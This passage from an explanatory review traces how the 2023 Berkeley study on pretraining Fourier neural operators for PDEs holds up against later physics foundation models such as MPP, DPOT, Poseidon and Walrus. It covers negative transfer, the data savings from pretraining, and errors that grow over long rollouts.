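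Whether the Berkeley models count as foundation models depends on the definition. The review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) deliberately uses a broad one, under which a model qualifies if pretraining improves its performance on a downstream task. It sets no minimum number or diversity of tasks. The Berkeley models easily meet this definition when new data are scarce.

The Berkeley models fall far short of the description of foundation models in the National Academies' *Foundation Models and Traditional Modeling* (2025), a chapter of a report advising the Energy Department. The key characteristics it lists include trillions of parameters, trillions of data points and pretraining on unlabelled data. The largest Berkeley model had 256 million parameters and was trained on solved examples. The scale in the list fits the largest language models, but requiring it would exclude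 most of the scientific models now called foundation models. The chapter's more useful point is that foundation models have not yet been shown to generalise across geometries or across initial and boundary conditions, which advanced classical solvers handle routinely.

Choi and colleagues did not expect to settle what counts as a foundation model. "We are opening a dialogue", Choi said in an LLNL article about their paper. By late 2026, researchers were still supplying their own definitions. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) sets six requirements to make its claim falsifiable but does not offer them as a universal definition. *FoundPDE* (2026), which presents a model that infers equations from data, uses the term in a "local and operational sense" to mean a model pretrained on a broad collection of one-dimensional PDEs and then reused. Stating such a test is probably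 more helpful than arguing over the label, because readers can check whether the model passes.

### What the authors claimed

In the Berkeley paper, Subramanian and colleagues claim less than some of this criticism implies. Their title begins with "Towards", and they conclude that their results demonstrate "a path towards building SciML foundation models" (SciML means scientific machine learning), not that they have built one. They also limit their conclusion about sharing one set of weights to small and moderate shifts, which matches what they found. However, they describe the mixed model as "paving the way for it to be used in the foundational sense", which goes further than the experiment does because the model was never tested on an unfamiliar equation.

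In the published version, the researchers defend their main limitation, the use of a single architecture, by arguing that the FNO performs well in many applications and that testing only one kept the study feasible. They say other architectures, such as vision transformers and DeepONets (another type of neural operator), need the same analysis. The results could differ considerably because the FNO suits these equations so well.

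The researchers also limited the study to two-dimensional problems and did not try pretraining on the equations themselves, which would penalise predictions that violate the PDE and so reduce the need for solved examples. They left more complex equations in space and time to future work. In Berkeley Lab's announcement, Gholami stressed that much about how these models generalise was still unexplored. The lack of time-dependent problems is probably the most serious of these limits for practical use. A model of weather or turbulence has to predict one state after another, so an error in one step affects every later step, and a steady-state test can't show how quickly those errors grow.

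## What later models and independent tests found

### Pretraining on unsolved problems

The 2023 method needed 32,768 solved examples per equation before the first new task. In a follow-up paper, Chen and colleagues, including three of the original authors, tried to avoid using solved examples by pretraining on the inputs alone. These inputs are the source and diffusion coefficients for Poisson's equation, and single snapshots of the system for time-dependent problems.

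The researchers gave the network two reconstruction tasks. In the first, they set a random share of the grid points to zero and trained the network to fill them in. In the second, they blurred the input by a random amount and trained it to restore the sharp version. Scientific measurements often come from scattered sensors or coarse grids, so they wanted a model that could handle both. After pretraining an FNO, they discarded the half of the network that rebuilds the input, added new output layers, and fine-tuned the new network on solved examples.

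The pretrained models needed between 500 and 800,000 fewer simulated solutions, depending on the problem, to match the best error of a model trained from scratch. The upper figure must come from the largest fluid-flow dataset, since no other has enough examples. It probably counts snapshots rather than whole simulations, so the number of simulations saved would be smaller. In the reaction-diffusion tests, every training-set size is a multiple of 101, the number of snapshots in one simulation, so each "example" there is apparently one snapshot.

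It is also unclear how much numerical solving the method avoids. For fluid flow, preparing the unsolved inputs took 45 to 50 per cent as long as producing the full solutions, a much smaller saving than for reaction-diffusion. The reaction-diffusion model was pretrained on 76,760 snapshots, which is exactly 760 simulations of 101 snapshots each. If those snapshots came from complete simulations, the full solutions had already been computed. The case for the method is stronger with measured data such as weather, where a single snapshot takes less effort to collect than a continuous record.

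For Poisson's equation, hiding no points worked best at every training-set size. The network then learned only to undo a slight blur or, in the smallest test, to copy its input. This still helped, which suggests that much of the benefit came from familiarity with the inputs and less from the difficulty of the task. Hiding points did help with fluid flow, where hiding 70 per cent of them worked best with 32 or fewer examples.

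Two smaller experiments address gaps in the 2023 paper. In the first, pretraining on Poisson and Helmholtz inputs together gave better results than pretraining on either alone, whereas the 2023 mixed model had only matched the single-equation models. But the joint model also had twice as many pretraining examples, which may explain the improvement. In the second, the team pretrained an FNO on Poisson's equation and fine-tuned it on Helmholtz, which is close to the test of an unfamiliar equation that the 2023 paper lacked. This model did worse than one pretrained on Helmholtz itself. The result is disappointing but falls short of negative transfer, in which a pretrained model does worse than the same model trained from scratch.

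Hemmasian and Barati Farimani (2024), in *Pretraining a Neural Operator in Lower Dimensions*, found another way to generate pretraining data with less computation. They solved equations in one dimension, trained a variant of the FNO on the results, and reused its weights in two dimensions. This cut the error by up to half for diffusion but did not bring the same gains for advection.

### From steady states to simulations over time

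Other groups moved to problems in which the solution changes over time. McCabe, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models*, trained transformers with up to 409 million parameters on four kinds of two-dimensional dynamics, mostly fluid flow. Their model, MPP, receives 16 successive snapshots and predicts the next. It isn't given the equation or its coefficients and has to infer their effect from the snapshots, so in principle it could also work on measured data.

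Multiple Physics Pretraining (MPP) also reports a simpler one-dimensional test. A model pretrained on 100,000 simulations of pure advection and 100,000 of pure diffusion, then fine-tuned on simulations with both, needed far fewer examples than a model trained from scratch. The Berkeley paper had not tested whether a network could handle a combination of terms it had never seen. The MPP result shows that pretraining on the terms separately helps a model learn the combination, but not that the model can combine them without fine-tuning.

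MPP also suggests that the FNO suits the 2023 paper's equations but not harder ones. On fast compressible flow, an FNO with 115 million parameters had an error of 0.145, while a transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.032. Both were trained on that system alone. Pretraining on all the systems lowered the transformer's error only to 0.028, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.019. Most of the improvement over the FNO therefore came from the architecture.

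In *DPOT*, Hao, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a model on more than 100,000 simulations from over ten datasets. They added noise to the input snapshots during training so that the model would tolerate errors in its own earlier predictions. Like the FNO, the model works on waves, but it applies one small shared network to all of them instead of learning a separate matrix for each, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the frequency cutoff.

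Poseidon, which Herde and colleagues published in 2024, is a transformer that predicts a system's state after a given time from its starting state. Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026) report in *Out-of-Distribution Transfer of PDE Foundation Models to Material Dynamics Under Extreme Loading* that it was pretrained on about 80,000 fluid simulations. Each simulation supplies many training pairs, because any snapshot can serve as the start and any later one as the target.

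These groups treat the 2023 study as an early step with narrow coverage. McCabe and colleagues fairly describe it as limited to steady, linear systems with periodic boundaries. Hao and colleagues call its three systems simple, but they also overstate its results by crediting it with finding that data from different equations "mutually boost others". According to Hemmasian and Barati Farimani, pretraining on a mix of equations became the main focus of many later projects, including MPP and DPOT. The 2023 paper seems to have influenced later work more through the question of pretraining on mixed equations than through its network.

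### When pretraining made models worse

In every comparison reported in the 2023 paper, the pretrained model did at least about as well as the one trained from scratch. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for the later models. The study tested five architectures (DPOT, MPP, Poseidon, MORPH and GPhyT, another physics transformer) on eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, turbulence and chemical reactions. Each model received five snapshots and predicted the next ten.

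To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared the medium-sized pretrained version of each architecture with the same architecture trained from scratch. Of the 40 pairs of architecture and equation, 15 (37.5 per cent) showed negative transfer, including six with MPP. On average, pretraining raised the error by 2.3 per cent.

That average depends heavily on one case. Pretraining tripled Poseidon's error on the Fisher-KPP equation, which describes a growing and spreading population, and this counts as a loss of 199 per cent. Losses, unlike gains, can exceed 100 per cent, so one large loss can outweigh several gains. Without this case, the average is a gain of about 2.7 per cent. The count of 15 is better evidence, and it is still a poor result for models meant to be reused widely.

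Poseidon's results also support the 2023 paper's finding that pretraining helps most when the new task resembles the old ones. Poseidon was pretrained only on fluid data. It gained 38 per cent on a decaying fluid flow and did worst on Fisher-KPP, which isn't a fluid problem. Zhou, Lorsung and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Strategies for Pretraining Neural Operators*, which compared pretraining methods across several networks and found a larger benefit when new data were scarce or similar to the pretraining data.

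The 2023 result on model size holds up less well. Chu and colleagues compared the medium and large pretrained versions with the small one, and the bigger model had the higher error in 20 of 80 comparisons. Nine of the 20 involved MORPH, and in six the difference was 3 per cent or less. Size usually helped, and the large version was the best of the three in 23 of the 40 pairs, but error fell at each step up in size in only 18.

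Chu and colleagues also changed the test conditions. When the time between snapshots fell outside the training range, the median error was 1.9 times the error on familiar conditions. When the starting state was simpler or more complex than any in training, it was 1.3 times as high as on familiar conditions. These results agree with the 2023 finding that errors rise outside the training range, and they show that the size of the rise depends on what changes. But Chu and colleagues kept each equation's coefficients fixed, so their test does not repeat the 2023 experiment on shifts in anisotropy or current. They also kept the total size of the training set fixed, so the test does not show whether pretraining would have helped more with only a few examples.

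### Errors that grow over time

Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, varied the number of examples. They fine-tuned DPOT, GPhyT, Poseidon and the newer, 1.3-billion-parameter Walrus on seven datasets, using between one and 64 simulations for most of them. They trained an FNO and a DeepONet from scratch on the same number of simulations. All the models then predicted by rollout, using their own predictions as input to predict further ahead.

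Over a short stretch, usually 11 snapshots, at least one fine-tuned model beat both baselines in 26 of 30 combinations of dataset and training-set size. Over the full simulation, at least one did so in 21 of 24. These results support the 2023 case for pretraining when data are scarce, and they come from much harder problems. However, the comparison favors pretraining because it sets the best of four pretrained models against the best of two others. The models also differ in size and design, whereas the 2023 comparison used identical networks.

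The reduction in the amount of data needed varied greatly. The table gives short-range errors, scaled so that a score of 1 is roughly the error from predicting each field's average everywhere.

| Dataset (simulations in the largest training set) | FNO, largest set | Walrus, one simulation | Walrus, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid moving a structure (32) | 0.380 | 0.313 | 0.109 |
| Flow past a cylinder (64) | 0.004 | 1.107 | 0.036 |
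| Flow past a controlled cylinder (64) | 0.277 | 0.921 | 0.077 |
| Flow past an airfoil (64) | 0.398 | 0.462 | 0.204 |
| Reaction-diffusion (64) | 0.210 | 0.101 | 0.026 |
| Incompressible flow (64) | 0.455 | 0.567 | 0.148 |
| Shock-driven mixing (1,024) | 0.105 | 0.393 | 0.113 |

On reaction-diffusion, Walrus did better with one simulation than the FNO did with 64, a reduction in data of the same order as the hundredfold one in 2023. On flow past a cylinder, the FNO trained from scratch on 64 simulations beat every pretrained model. The results on shock-driven mixing partly reversed the 2023 pattern. The FNO narrowly led with one or four simulations, but Poseidon led from 16 upwards, so pretraining gave an advantage only with more data.

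The 2023 experiments could not measure how errors grow over a rollout. Of the 144 trained models for which Park and colleagues had both short and full results, 140 had a higher error over the full simulation. The median increase was a factor of 2.04. Over the short stretch, 104 models had an error below 1, but only 53 did over the full simulation. Twelve had errors above 10, and one GPhyT model reached about 10¹². These counts include the FNO and DeepONet models, so growing errors are a problem for learned simulators in general and not a side effect of pretraining.

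A model with low short-range error can still have high error over a full simulation. On flow past a cylinder with 64 training simulations, the FNO and GPhyT had similar short-range errors, 0.0043 and 0.0054, but over the full simulation the FNO's error was 0.015 and GPhyT's was 0.69. This may be partly due to how developers choose which version of a model to keep. Five of the six training recipes kept the version with the lowest error on a single step. Only the Walrus recipe used errors over several steps, and Walrus had the lowest full-length error in 16 of 24 cases. Even so, its median error growth was 2.70, higher than the overall figure, partly because it started from lower errors.

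The hundredfold reduction in the number of examples needed was measured in 2023 on steady-state problems, so it may not hold for a model that has to run for a hundred steps.

### Shocks, cracks and a return to Poisson's equation

Rautela and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, avoided rollouts by training models to predict the last snapshot of a simulation directly from the first. This makes their test closer in form to the 2023 one, although the physics is much further from the pretraining data. Their two datasets cover shock waves from explosives passing through layers of metal and plastic, and cracks spreading through tungsten. Both produce sharp breaks in the solution, which are far less common in the mostly fluid-based pretraining data.

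The researchers compared fine-tuning with training from scratch for small versions of Poseidon (21 million parameters) and MORPH (7 million), using 100 to 1,600 shock simulations and 4,000 to 64,000 fracture simulations. Pretraining helped Poseidon on both, most clearly with the smaller training sets. It helped MORPH a little on shocks but hurt it on fracture, another case of negative transfer. Several of the researchers had helped build MORPH, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate that result.

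Where pretraining did help, its advantage shrank as the training set grew, as it had in the 2023 paper. At most, pretraining roughly halved the mean squared error, which reduces the typical error by about 30 per cent. This can't be compared directly with the 2023 result, which measured how many fewer examples a pretrained model needed to reach a given accuracy. But the gain was smaller than those reported for Poseidon and MORPH on their developers' own benchmarks, and it is consistent with the 2023 finding that pretraining helps less when the new task differs greatly from the pretraining data.

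On shocks, MORPH trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned Poseidon at every training-set size. The comparison was uneven because Poseidon worked on images shrunk from 1,120 by 400 points to 128 by 128, while MORPH used the full grid. Still, a practical user may benefit more from a model that accepts the data at full resolution than from one with better pretraining.

In *Physics-Informed Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models for Partial Differential Equations*, Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues (2026) returned to steady problems. They fine-tuned the small Poseidon model on Poisson's equation without showing it any solutions, by penalising predictions that violated the equation. The Berkeley team had not tried this in 2023. Accuracy was competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on solved examples. Combining the two methods worked better on unfamiliar sources, such as checkerboards and spirals, when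 solved examples were very scarce.

If this works on harder equations, the number of solved examples, the main measure in the 2023 paper, will matter less. However, the user must know the equation, which rules out many uses on measured data, and this kind of training is often less stable. Medvedev and colleagues also tried versions of Poseidon with 158 million and 629 million parameters and saw no significant improvement on Poisson's equation. In the 2023 paper, the largest model had benefited most from pretraining on the same equation. Poseidon was pretrained on moving fluids, so a larger model may have learned little more that applied to a steady diffusion problem.

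### The role of the Energy Department's laboratories

Researchers at Energy Department laboratories contributed to much of this later work. Berkeley Lab staff co-wrote the 2024 follow-up, and one of the MPP researchers worked in the lab's physics division with support from the department's Office of Science. Los Alamos researchers built MORPH and ran the shock and fracture tests, and one of them also worked on the benchmark by Chu and colleagues. The Los Alamos team wants future pretraining data to include shocks and fracture, which matter for spacecraft, hypersonic vehicles and experiments with explosives.
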